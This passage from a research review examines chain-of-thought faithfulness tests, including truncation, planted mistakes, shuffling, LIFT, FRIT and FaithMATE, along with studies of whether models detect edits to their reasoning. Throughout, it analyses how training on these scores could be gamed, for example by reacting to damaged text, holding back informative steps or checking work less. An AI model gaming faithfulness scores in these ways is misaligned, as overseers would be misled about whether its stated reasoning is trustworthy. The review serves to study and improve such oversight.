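The title of the paper by Hsia and colleagues refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop measuring what people chose it for once it becomes a target. Comprehensiveness may be a useful measure of a classifier that nobody has optimized for it, but for the wrapped classifier it mostly reflects how well the detector works.

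Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) had already found a related decline in the evaluation of explanations. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, they studied ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard that scores each system's explanations against ones marked by people. The scores correlated poorly with human ratings of the explanations and became less informative the more they were used. Because these scores concern how good an explanation seems to its readers, the finding is not direct evidence about faithfulness.

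Some researchers have proposed retraining models on edited text so that it is no longer unfamiliar, but tests that do this can still be exploited. Hsia and colleagues also attacked EVAL-X, a test that judges highlighted words with a separate model trained on texts with random words missing. They took the label the classifier had predicted and highlighted the words in the text that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten such words, the separate model recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier with the full text. That was close enough to pass, although they had chosen the words without using any information about how the classifier reached its decision.

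Hsia and colleagues answer the objection that anyone determined to cheat can beat any benchmark. They argue that benchmarks exist for people to try to do well on them within the rules, so a good one must be hard to improve on without real progress. Their example is ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which lowering the error rate took real advances in computer vision. By that standard, it matters how a model trained on perturbation tests would most easily raise its score. The wrapper shows that scores can rise without better explanations, but not that training would raise them that way.

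### Whether language models notice edits to their reasoning

A language model could take that route only if it could tell an edited chain of thought from an ordinary one. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested four open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. They used graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and competition mathematics. They edited half of each model's chains and asked the model whether each chain had been edited, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

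In one version, the model read a finished reasoning chain and then judged whether it had been edited. The edit deleted the second half, substituted another model's chain for the same problem, or inserted a sentence about the Amazon rainforest. In another version, the model received only the first half of a chain, possibly edited, and had to continue the reasoning and report any tampering. Accuracy was generally a little above 50%, often by a margin that was not statistically significant. On the science and general-knowledge questions, most results were no better than chance even when half the chain was missing.

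All of these models were warned that someone might have modified their reasoning. In preliminary trials without the warning, they did not comment on the edits.

Napa and colleagues then edited every chain, told the model what kind of edit they had made, and asked where it was. On MMLU-Pro, the models' success rates for finding an inserted irrelevant sentence ranged from 42.5% (GPT-OSS) to 89.5% (Qwen). For a deleted or paraphrased step, every model's success rate was in the low single digits.

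The irrelevance of the inserted sentences seems to explain most of the difference. When the inserted sentence was on the topic of the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, accuracy at detecting it fell well below chance. This accuracy was measured in the yes-or-no version of the task, so it is not directly comparable with the success rates for finding the edit. The models were also about as good at spotting edits in other models' chains as in their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were recognizing abnormal reasoning in general and had no special knowledge of their own style.

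This suggests that the choice of edit matters a great deal in perturbation tests. Inserting an irrelevant fact gives the model an obvious cue that the text was edited. A plausible wrong step is a much weaker cue, as is a deleted step, at least in a long chain. A deletion might be easier to detect in the baker's problem, because its chain has only three sentences, and removing "Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls" leaves the number 24 unexplained. In one of the few successful cases with a deletion, Kimi detected that a chain discussing the answer options in order had skipped from G to I.

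### Replaced chat turns and tampered thoughts

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger recognition in some proprietary models. A prefill is text that an experimenter puts into a model's side of the conversation as if the model had written it.

In their most controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, replacing one of the assistant's turns in most versions with text from another source. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that turn. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at rating replaced turns as more suspicious than original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. Three older GPT models scored below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the original turns as more suspicious. When asked only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1%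 of its replies.

Noticing that something was wrong and locating it turned out to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the worst at identifying the replaced sentences, with an F1 score of 0.117. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.545, even though it rated replaced turns as less suspicious on average. A shortcut on perturbation tests would require only the first ability, because a model can change its answer when a chain of reasoning looks wrong without knowing which step is at fault.

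These were chat turns, which differ from reasoning steps in length and purpose. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a perturbation test, using trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, on which a model gave the same answer across seven rewordings. They inserted reasoning that leaned toward the other option, broke it off mid-sentence, and let the model continue. Then they asked the model whether any of the text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized about 35% of the tampered reasoning and never flagged untampered text. With more explicit questioning, it recognized 95%. The closed models' hidden reasoning could not be edited, so the experiment used a visible imitation of it for those models.

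The absence of false alarms matters more for the shortcut than the modest 35% detection rate. A model that ignored its chain entirely would otherwise never change its answer. If it switched whenever a signal of this quality appeared, it would change 35% of its answers under perturbation and lose no accuracy on intact chains. This is a calculation of what the signal would make possible, and Claude did not behave this way.

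Some of the cues were superficial. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, the Claude models detected it much more often. In a separate experiment with transcripts of longer tasks, a software tool left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own. Perturbation tests can leave similar traces. In the Adding Mistake test, a second model writes the altered sentence, so a model trained on this test could learn to react to the change of style without checking the arithmetic.

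### Reporting an edit and being affected by it

Most of these experiments measure what a model says when asked about an edit. A perturbation test includes no question about the edit and records only the model's answer to the task, which can change whether or not the model could report the reason.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measured both kinds of reaction at once. As a model writes its answer, the benchmark replaces every "the" with an odd word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model has to continue from there. Nineteen open models each answered 100 simple factual questions with 101 different substitutions. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra" and then corrected itself to Canberra.

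To measure the effect on the model's predictions, Cetoli used surprisal. For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, it is

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30. Cetoli averaged it over the eight tokens after each substitution and compared the result with the average for an untouched answer to the same question. It rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of the next token fell to about 58% of its usual level.

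A panel of three of the 19 tested models judged what the replies said. Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on an out-of-place word. Less than 0.1% of all replies identified the cause, a substituted word. Models that commented usually attributed the word to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

A larger rise in surprisal did not mean more frequent comments on the odd word. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, commented in 13% of its replies, and Mistral-Small-24B, with the second-largest, commented in 3%. Qwen2.5-14B commented most often, but its surprisal rose by only 0.18. A model's predictions can therefore change considerably without any comment in its reply. These were blatant substitutions in short answers, not edits to reasoning, and text with "scarf" in place of "the" would be hard for any model to continue. Greater surprisal is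 also not a clean signal that a model could use to decide when to switch.

Wang and colleagues found a similar separation in behavior. Besides asking Claude Opus 4.5 about the inserted text, they recorded whether it went along with that text or moved back toward its usual preference. The two often came apart:

| Where the inserted text was | Recognized it but went along with it (%) | Did not recognize it but moved away from it (%) |
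|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| At the start of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| In an earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

Across eight models and all three kinds of tampering, how accurately a model recognized inserted text had almost no correlation with how often it moved away from that text ($r = 0.08$). Unfamiliar style mainly affected recognition, while disagreement with the model's own preference mainly affected whether the model moved away.

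A model that moves away from inserted text usually returns to its original answer, which counts against it in a perturbation test, just as correcting a planted error does. In one reply from the experiments by Napa and colleagues, for example, Kimi pointed out the stray sentence about the Amazon in a probability problem and still answered correctly. So noticing an edit may well lower a released model's perturbation score. To use the shortcut, a model would have to abandon an answer it would otherwise have kept. It is unlikely to do that by default, so training would have to teach it.

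### What training could add

A trained model might still learn to detect edits, even though released models did so at close to chance. Nobody had trained those models for the task, and Napa and colleagues acknowledge that further training might improve detection. They also expect the best detectors to be proprietary models, which they could not test. Hsia and colleagues built their case detector from BERT, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained for the task either, and it became accurate after three passes through labeled examples.

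The clearest evidence that training can teach large language models to recognize interference comes from activation steering, in which an experimenter leaves the text unchanged and adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push it toward some concept. In *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025), seven models learned through fine-tuning to report this steering, including for concepts that were not part of their training. The best model detected 95.5% of the injections, with no false alarms, and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. Detection was spread across the network, with successive layers gradually turning many different injected vectors toward one shared direction, which amounts to a general signal of interference.

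The fine-tuned models were also more susceptible to steering than the originals, so training a model to detect interference does not determine how it will respond. Training on perturbation scores would instead reward a particular response, and the model could learn to use any signal that helps it produce that response.

A model's ability to recognise edited text may depend on how the question is worded. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found that fine-tuning made most models better at telling their own replies from prefilled ones, mainly because they accepted more of their own replies as intended. The improvement appeared with the question used in training but not with a differently worded question about tampering.

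### Where the comparison with classifiers is weak

Hsia and colleagues designed their wrapper to exploit the scores. They labelled the edited texts, trained a separate detector on them, and wrote the rule for each case by hand. A language model in training gets none of this and would have to learn from the reward both how to recognise edited text and how to respond to it.

The reward might still act much like labels for intact and altered text. Suppose training rewards the correct answer when the chain is intact and a different answer when it is altered. Any feature that distinguishes intact from altered chains then helps the model predict which answer earns the reward, whether or not the developer meant to teach that feature. This is an inference from how such rewards work, and the classifier experiments do not test it.

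The classifiers can also detect edits more easily. Their highlighted words were the top 10% of each text, so one edited version was a handful of disconnected words and the other was a text full of gaps. An altered reasoning step can be a fluent sentence. To recognize that "Four trays of 6 make 28 rolls" is wrong, a model must read the step and multiply, which is much of what it must do to rely on the step. For edits like this, learning to switch whenever a step is wrong may be no easier than learning to follow the step. The shortcut has a clearer advantage when the edit is an irrelevant fact, a broken sentence or a change of style, because the model can spot these without working through the problem.

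The wrapper also keeps ordinary and edited texts strictly apart, whereas a language model handles both with the same weights. A model that learns to switch its answer after odd-looking text could do the same in normal use, where its own chains contain gaps and slips. If that turned correct answers into wrong ones, a reward for accuracy would discourage the habit. The reward would discourage it less in chains with real errors, where the original answer is more often wrong and switching does less harm.

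Reliance may also be easier to strengthen than recognition of edited text. If a model already carries some planted errors forward, training can reinforce that behavior, whereas the classifiers inside the wrapper had no such alternative. Which behavior grows faster will depend on the model, the edits and the reward, and only experiments on trained language models can measure it.

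## Training a model on the effects of altered steps

Developers can build perturbation tests into training in two ways. In continuation training, they alter a step in a chain of thought, have the model write what comes next, and fine-tune the model on the result. In chain selection, they have the model write several chains, run a perturbation test on each, and train the model to prefer the chains whose answers change most easily under the test.

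Continuation training directly changes how a model responds to altered text, so it could teach the model to react to damaged text. Chain selection uses altered text only to calculate a score, then makes the model's own unaltered chain more or less likely based on that score, so its most direct effect is on how the model writes.

### FRODO

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 counterfactual reasoning chains, which lead to a different answer, and found that it changed its answer only 30% of the time. To address this, they developed FRODO, an early method for training a model to follow the chain it reads. In FRODO, one small model writes a chain and another reads it and answers. A larger model writes the correct and counterfactual chains used to train the answering model.

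Write $x$ for the question, $c^{+}$ and $a^{+}$ for the correct chain and answer, and $c^{-}$ and $a^{-}$ for the counterfactual chain and the answer it leads to. Two of the losses that the answering model minimizes are

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(a^{+} \mid x, c^{+}), \qquad L_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(a^{-} \mid x, c^{-}).$$

The sum also includes a margin-ranking loss, which trains the model to score the correct answer at least 1 higher after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one.

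Suppose the counterfactual chain for the baker's problem says that four trays make 28 rolls. The counterfactual loss falls only if the model gives more probability to 19, the answer this chain implies. The margin-ranking loss falls if the model gives less probability to 15, regardless of which answers gain it. FRODO therefore combines a reward for following the chain with a reward for sensitivity to changes in it.

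To see what each loss contributed, Paul and colleagues swapped correct chains for counterfactual ones, both written by GPT-4, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on chains | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
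| FRODO without the margin-ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

Removing the counterfactual loss did more harm. But StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions and QuaRel offers two options, so a model that abandons the correct answer can only choose the other one. The measure therefore cannot distinguish a model that follows the new chain from one that only drops its old answer. Paul and colleagues also noticed that chains for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and that the model with ordinary fine-tuning had learned to copy it.

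### How LIFT works

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, wanted a method that needs no human filtering and no second model to write the training data. They later revised it and renamed it LIFT. Both versions alter steps in much the same way, but FRIT is a form of chain selection, while LIFT uses continuation training. LIFT works as follows:

1. It finds the group of facts closest in meaning to a reasoning step and takes one fact from that group. The collection contains about 350,000 facts in 5,000 groups. Some 250,000 are statements from the database Wikidata, such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", and the rest are simple sums. For "Four trays of 6 make 24 rolls", the fact might be "7 + 15 = 22".
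2. The model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step, perhaps as "Seven trays and 15 more make 22".
3. The model continues from the altered step, perhaps with "The baker sells 9 of them. That leaves 22 − 9 = 13."
4. LIFT calculates how far the log-probability of the original answer, 15, has dropped.
5. It keeps the examples with scores between 0.5 and 8 and fine-tunes the model on them. A drop of 0.5 leaves the answer with about 61% of its earlier probability, and a drop of 8 leaves it with about 0.03%.

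In symbols, let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the original steps, $\tilde{s}_i$ the altered step, and $s'_{i+1}, \dots, s'_m$ the steps that the model writes after it. The score of step $i$ is

$$\log P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_n) - \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, \tilde{s}_i, s'_{i+1}, \dots, s'_m).$$

The fine-tuning loss uses a coefficient, $\eta$, to weight the correct answer differently from other tokens, so that the model keeps its accuracy while it learns from altered chains.

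Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 examples each. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 1.33 after LIFT, compared with 0.58 for the comparison model. This means that replacing a step typically left the original answer with about 26% of its probability after LIFT, compared with 56% for the comparison model. For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, the score was 0.72 after LIFT and 0.07 for the comparison model, which correspond to about 49% and 93% of the original probability.

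These differences are large, but Swaroop and colleagues had fine-tuned the comparison models on final answers only, which might itself teach a model to answer without using its chain. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) report some evidence for this concern from a related kind of training. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 tasks, with a reward that depended only on the answer. On 19 of the tasks, truncating the chain had less effect after training than before. Part of LIFT's advantage may therefore come from the comparison models relying less on their chains after fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use a model fine-tuned on its own unaltered chains along with the answers.

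### Disruption in the training data

An irrelevant fact does not imply any particular new answer, so LIFT's score cannot show whether the model moved to the right one. It measures only how far the model moved from its original answer.

After reading "Seven trays and 15 more make 22", a model that follows the text might answer 13, and a model that loses track might answer 33. In both cases 15 becomes less likely, so both examples can enter the training set. A third model might ignore the stray sentence, multiply 4 by 6 again, and answer 15. That is the most sensible response to an irrelevant fact, but the example scores close to zero and LIFT discards it. LIFT therefore favors examples in which the altered step disrupted the answer, whatever the cause, and a model trained on them can learn to abandon its answer when a sentence looks out of place.

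Some edits are relevant. The rewriting prompt tells the model to make the new content contradict the original step, so some edits may be errors such as "Four trays of 6 make 22 rolls". An error like this implies an answer, and training on continuations that carry it forward could strengthen the model's reliance on its stated reasoning. Swaroop and colleagues describe LIFT as training the model to stay logically consistent while it continues from an altered step. The outcome may depend on the mix of relevant and irrelevant edits, which the score does not take into account.

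They also varied the weight on the correct answer. In the table, 1 is the normal setting and 0 removes the correct answer from training altogether. The results are for GSM8K:

| Model | Weight on the correct answer | LIFT score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 2.291 | 24.1 |
| | 0.5 | 1.862 | 43.3 |
| | 1 | 1.715 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3.138 | 39.2 |
| | 0.5 | 1.809 | 81.7 |
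| | 1 | 1.330 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 1.398 | 76.7 |
| | 0.5 | 1.356 | 85.8 |
| | 1 | 1.124 | 90.0 |

Without answer supervision, Qwen3-8B has by far the highest score but gets fewer than half as many problems right. Swaroop and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy, and suggest that the lower accuracy might be acceptable in applications that need maximum transparency.

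The same numbers would also appear if training had made the model so fragile that slips in its own chains led to wrong answers. A model that relies more on its steps could also lose accuracy, because it would follow its own errors instead of recovering from them. Or the model may have learned to imitate derailed reasoning, since the filter collected examples of it. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

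One of their example questions asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a genre of dance music, at a funeral. It also states that funerals are somber and rarely involve dancing, and that raves are energetic. The original Qwen3-4B answers "True" after four steps, and replacing any of them has no measurable effect. After LIFT, the model gives the same answer after three steps, which score 2.976, 3.058 and 3.016. Swaroop and colleagues take this as a sign that each step now helps determine the conclusion.

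A score of about 3 means that "True" keeps no more than about 5% probability once a single step changes. Yet the question still contains everything needed to answer it, so a model that uses the question should still favor "True". The scores are also nearly identical, although one step describes the music, one describes funerals, and one draws the conclusion. A general reaction to disturbance would be more likely to produce this pattern than reliance on each step's content would. But this is a single example, chosen to illustrate the method, and the replacement sentences may have directly contradicted the question.

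### Scores that LIFT did not train on

Swaroop and colleagues anticipated the objection that they were evaluating the models on the test used in training. They therefore reported two more scores, which also rose. The static score replaces a step but keeps all the later steps as they were. The truncation score removes the step and everything after it, in the manner of the early-answering test by Lanham and colleagues:

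$$\text{static}_i = \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_n) - \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, \tilde{s}_i, s_{i+1}, \dots, s_n),$$

$$\text{truncation}_i = \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_n) - \log P(a \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

They argue that the improvement must extend beyond the training test, because LIFT never trains on chains that have a fixed ending or stop early. Truncation also adds no text, so it avoids the unnatural sentences that an altered step can introduce.

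This rules out the narrowest version of the shortcut, because a model that had learned to react only to inserted facts would not be expected to do better on truncation. But all the scores rise when the probability of the original answer falls, and none of them rewards keeping the answer when it should stay the same. A model that lost confidence after any disturbance, including an abrupt ending, would score higher on all of them.

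The scores also share their first term, the log-probability of the answer with the intact chain. Suppose training raises a model's confidence in its usual answers from 0.60 to 0.95 but doesn't change how it responds to altered steps. Every score still rises by ln(0.95/0.60), or about 0.46.

The static score is especially hard to interpret as a measure of reliance. If an edit replaces the first sentence of the baker's chain but leaves "That leaves 24 − 9 = 15" in place, a model that follows the text to the end should still answer 15. Swaroop and colleagues similarly point out that the static score will be close to zero for earlier steps if the last step calculates the answer. On math problems, then, a rising static score may mean that the model has become more easily disturbed by an odd sentence, even when the final calculation is intact. Reliance is a more plausible explanation on questions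 such as the one about the funeral, where several facts together support a conclusion.

An evaluation would need edits that should not change the answer, such as a reworded step, to distinguish these explanations. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are only proxies and that a model trained with LIFT could appear more faithful than it is. They advise against using it in safety-critical settings without human review or an independent check.

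### How a model can write for the test

Chain selection was first used to choose training examples. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) scored chains for faithfulness by early answering and used the most faithful ones for fine-tuning and as worked examples in prompts.

FRIT builds such chains step by step. It replaces a step with an irrelevant fact, has the model continue, and keeps the original step if the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it deletes that step and everything after it, has the model write a new ending with the same answer, and tests again. Every step in the finished chain has passed the test. FRIT then trains the model to prefer this chain to one in which an irrelevant fact has replaced a random step. The model can satisfy that preference by avoiding irrelevant facts, whether or not it uses the rest of its chain.

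The gains were small. On GSM8K, the share of altered steps that changed the answer rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for the older Mistral-7B, and from 32.9% to 33.6% for Qwen3-8B, well within the margin of error. Mistral's highest share, 83.9% before training, came on StrategyQA, where it answered only 27.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Guessing would do better, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Swaroop and colleagues also sampled answers with some randomness, so an unstable model would change its answer even without an edit.

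Most later work on chain selection uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the reward includes a perturbation score, training reinforces the chain that earned the score, not the text the model produced after the edit. Because the same weights produce both, training could still make the model react more to damaged text, but writing different chains is a more direct way to raise the reward.

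For truncation, the model can leave the information that determines the answer until the end of its chain. The usual chain for the baker's problem states the 24 rolls in its first sentence. Another invented chain is vague until its last sentence: "The trays tell us how many rolls there are. The sales reduce that number. That leaves 4 × 6 − 9 = 15." Given either whole chain, the model assigns 15 a probability of 0.90.

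| | Probability of 15 with no sentences | With one | With two | Average drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chain | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Chain that holds back | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The vague chain scores higher because its early sentences do not help determine the answer. Its last step may well produce the answer, so the stated reasoning is not necessarily fake. But an overseer learns less from it, and the higher score does not mean that the model relies more on its reasoning as a whole.

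*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such placement by inserting a sentence containing the answer at different points in otherwise unchanged chains. Depending on where the sentence stood, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the Adding Mistake score from 0.36 to 0.54.

A reward based on planted mistakes gives the model a different incentive, which is to check its work less, because it gets no reward for correcting a mistake. This could count as greater reliance on the stated reasoning, since the model then follows its written steps even when they are wrong, but it also removes one benefit of reasoning in writing, the chance to catch mistakes.

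### Chain selection in experiments

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues report the most favorable results. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares the probability of the answer after the first $k$ tokens of the chain, $p_k$, with its probability after all $T$ tokens, $p_T$:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

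JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. To save computation during training, the researchers cut the chain at ten points instead of at every token. Adding CIR to the reward for correct answers raised CIR, and accuracy stayed about the same.

They also tested whether the chains contained enough information for another model to reach an answer. They removed the final answer from each chain and gave the chain to GPT-4o-mini, with and without the question. If GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times, the chain counted as sufficient. Training on CIR generally raised this score too, and models trained on these rewards still showed gains when the researchers removed restatements of the question from the chains. This is evidence against the worry that truncation rewards simply produce vague text. But the test is lenient,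 as they acknowledge. The vague chain above would probably pass, because "4 × 6 − 9" is enough to work out the answer.

In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 4B, Yu, Chen and colleagues found much less encouraging results. They trained the model on two kinds of puzzle, one about relationships between people and one about filling in number grids. They rewarded correct answers and, in most versions, added a perturbation score to that reward. They then tested accuracy on five kinds of puzzle not used in training. They also gave the models misleading hints and, when a hint changed a correct answer, checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain.

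| Reward added to correctness | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) | Average length (tokens) | Hints acknowledged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 1,890 | 18.8 |
| Early answering | 34.2 | 350 | 4.8 |
| CIR | 34.2 | 316 | 10.7 |
| Adding Mistake | 43.0 | 754 | 16.1 |
| Shuffled steps | 46.8 | 1,762 | 34.0 |

Both truncation rewards made chains less than a fifth as long. Another model judged 41% of the steps to be informative with early answering and 31% with CIR, compared with 52% when the reward was correctness alone. Only 27% of the chains with early answering and 30% with CIR explicitly derived the final answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to leave out useful information, so the answer depended more on guesswork and was likely to change wherever the chain was cut off.

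Rewarding correct answers did little to prevent this. The truncation rewards lowered accuracy by only 1.5 to 2 points on new problems of the two kinds used in training, so the model could cut most of its reasoning and still be nearly as accurate. Accuracy fell more on unfamiliar puzzles.

With the Adding Mistake reward, the share of reasoning chains with words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. On one arithmetic game, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%. Both changes are consistent with the incentive to check less.

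These experiments are the clearest evidence that language models change how they write when training rewards perturbation scores, but they do not show a model detecting damaged text and switching its answer.

It is unclear why CIR worked so much better in one set of experiments than in the other. The base models and tasks differed, and only Yu, Chen and colleagues withheld the perturbation reward from wrong answers. The choice of training puzzles also mattered. When they trained Gemma on the number grids alone, CIR raised accuracy on new puzzles to 43.4%, compared with 39.2% when they rewarded only correctness. A truncation reward therefore neither always harms reasoning nor reliably improves it.

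A smaller experiment found no clear effect in either direction. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. A correct decision earned a reward of 1, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. The trained model scored 0.549 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives speaking and silence equal weight. The original model scored 0.536, and a model rewarded for correctness alone scored 0.520. These differences were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same training.

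Mendi and Bent also warn that removing reasoning can switch a model into a different mode. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, it spoke up in 98.9% of cases where it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasoned first. A decision can therefore change because the model has stopped reasoning, regardless of what its reasoning said.

### Shuffling the steps

To avoid rewarding the loss of information, Yu, Chen and colleagues proposed CRoS, which keeps every step and shuffles the order. If $\ell(c)$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the question and chain $c$, and $\tilde{c}_1, \dots, \tilde{c}_M$ are shuffled versions of $c$, the score is

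$$\ell(c) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{c}_j).$$

Training used two shuffled versions of each chain. As the table shows, this reward gave the highest accuracy on new puzzles and led the model to acknowledge the most hints, with little change in length.

Using a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the score blocks the damage shortcut, because the model in training cannot raise its reward by learning to react to shuffled text. It can only write chains that are harder for the frozen copy to use when the order changes. For the same reason, the score does not measure whether the trained model relies on its own steps. A shuffled chain is also still off-distribution text. If the baker's chain begins with "That leaves 24 − 9 = 15", it still states the answer, and any loss of confidence may come from the strange order.

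The comparison with other rewards also has weak points. Yu, Chen and colleagues gave their own reward a weight of 0.3 and the others a weight of 1.0, following earlier work. They report trying the lower weight only for Adding Mistake, where it did worse. A weaker truncation reward might have shortened the chains less. The narrow range of CRoS scores, from 0.07 to 0.12, also does not show on its own that CRoS is much less sensitive to the position of a revealing sentence, as they claim, because the other scores use different units. The highest CRoS score is about 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for Adding Mistake and 2.7 times for early answering.

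The model trained with CRoS was also the most likely to adopt a wrong suggestion from the user or the prompt, and it was less likely than the original model to decline unanswerable questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues think this may be unavoidable when a model relies more on its stated reasoning, since it will also follow a bad idea that enters that reasoning. If so, greater reliance would help an overseer understand the model but might not make it behave better.

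### The case for optimizing consistency

Despite these problems, *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues for more training of this general kind. It points out that standard training judges each response separately, while many failures are visible only when someone compares responses. For example, a model's praise for an essay may look reasonable until the model criticizes the same essay for a user who dislikes it. The paper proposes training on relations between responses and lists the faithfulness of chains of thought as one application.

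Their method uses a consistency function, $\phi$, which scores a set of inputs $x_{1:n}$ together with the model's outputs $y_{1:n}$. In one version, a relation $R$ between the inputs requires a relation $S$ between the outputs, and $\phi$ is 0 if the model meets the requirement and −1 if it does not. Training then maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\big],$$

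where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is an ordinary training objective for a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

The main practical argument is that consistency is easier to check than correctness. A developer who does not know the right answer can often still tell whether two answers are consistent, and a language model can do much of the checking. Pres and colleagues also argue that a model that correctly explains its own behavior would be easier to audit, even if it lost some accuracy.

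For chains of thought, their main example changes the prompt instead of the reasoning. If the chain identifies a factor as decisive, the experimenter changes that factor and checks whether the model's behavior changes as the chain implies. They see the tests by Lanham and colleagues as another form of the same idea.

They recognize that a model can satisfy a consistency function in useless ways, such as giving answers so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also cite evidence that consistency training can make sycophancy worse, and warn that reward hacking remains possible when human feedback defines consistency.

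*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a training method that failed. The experimenters trained models that read images and text, and rewarded them only when the answer was correct and the chain of thought supported it. Some training examples included a correct caption or a correct piece of reasoning. The models learned to follow this text instead of learning to distinguish valid from invalid reasoning.

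Ordinary training might not prevent the damage shortcut. Suppose $R$ is "the second input contains an altered step" and $S$ is "the answers differ". A model that switches its answer whenever a chain looks damaged satisfies this rule every time. If it never mistakes an intact chain for a damaged one, the ordinary objective does not penalize the shortcut. The shortcut is harder to use if $S$ specifies the answer that the altered step implies, or if another rule requires the answer to stay the same after a harmless rewording.

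Pres and colleagues argue that deceptive strategies become harder to sustain when the constraints cover a rich enough set of inputs. That argument gives little support to training on LIFT's score or on truncation alone, because every constraint in such training requires the model to change its answer.

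## What happens to other tests when a model is trained on one

If training makes a model rely more on its reasoning, the model should also do better on tests it wasn't trained on. Swaroop and colleagues reported such gains for LIFT, the revised version of FRIT, but all of their scores rise when the original answer becomes less likely. The paraphrase test is a useful check because it requires the answer to stay the same. Sun and colleagues included it in FaithMATE, a framework for training a model on one faithfulness test and measuring how its scores on the others change.

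### How FaithMATE works

FaithMATE is a form of chain selection, so the model never trains on altered text. It writes 40 chains for each question, and the researchers score every chain with the same test. They then train the model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning makes the highest-scoring chain more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also makes the lowest-scoring chain less likely. Write $y_w$ for the best chain, $y_l$ for the worst, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the original. DPO minimizes

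$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the model comes to favor the best chain over the worst more strongly than the original did.

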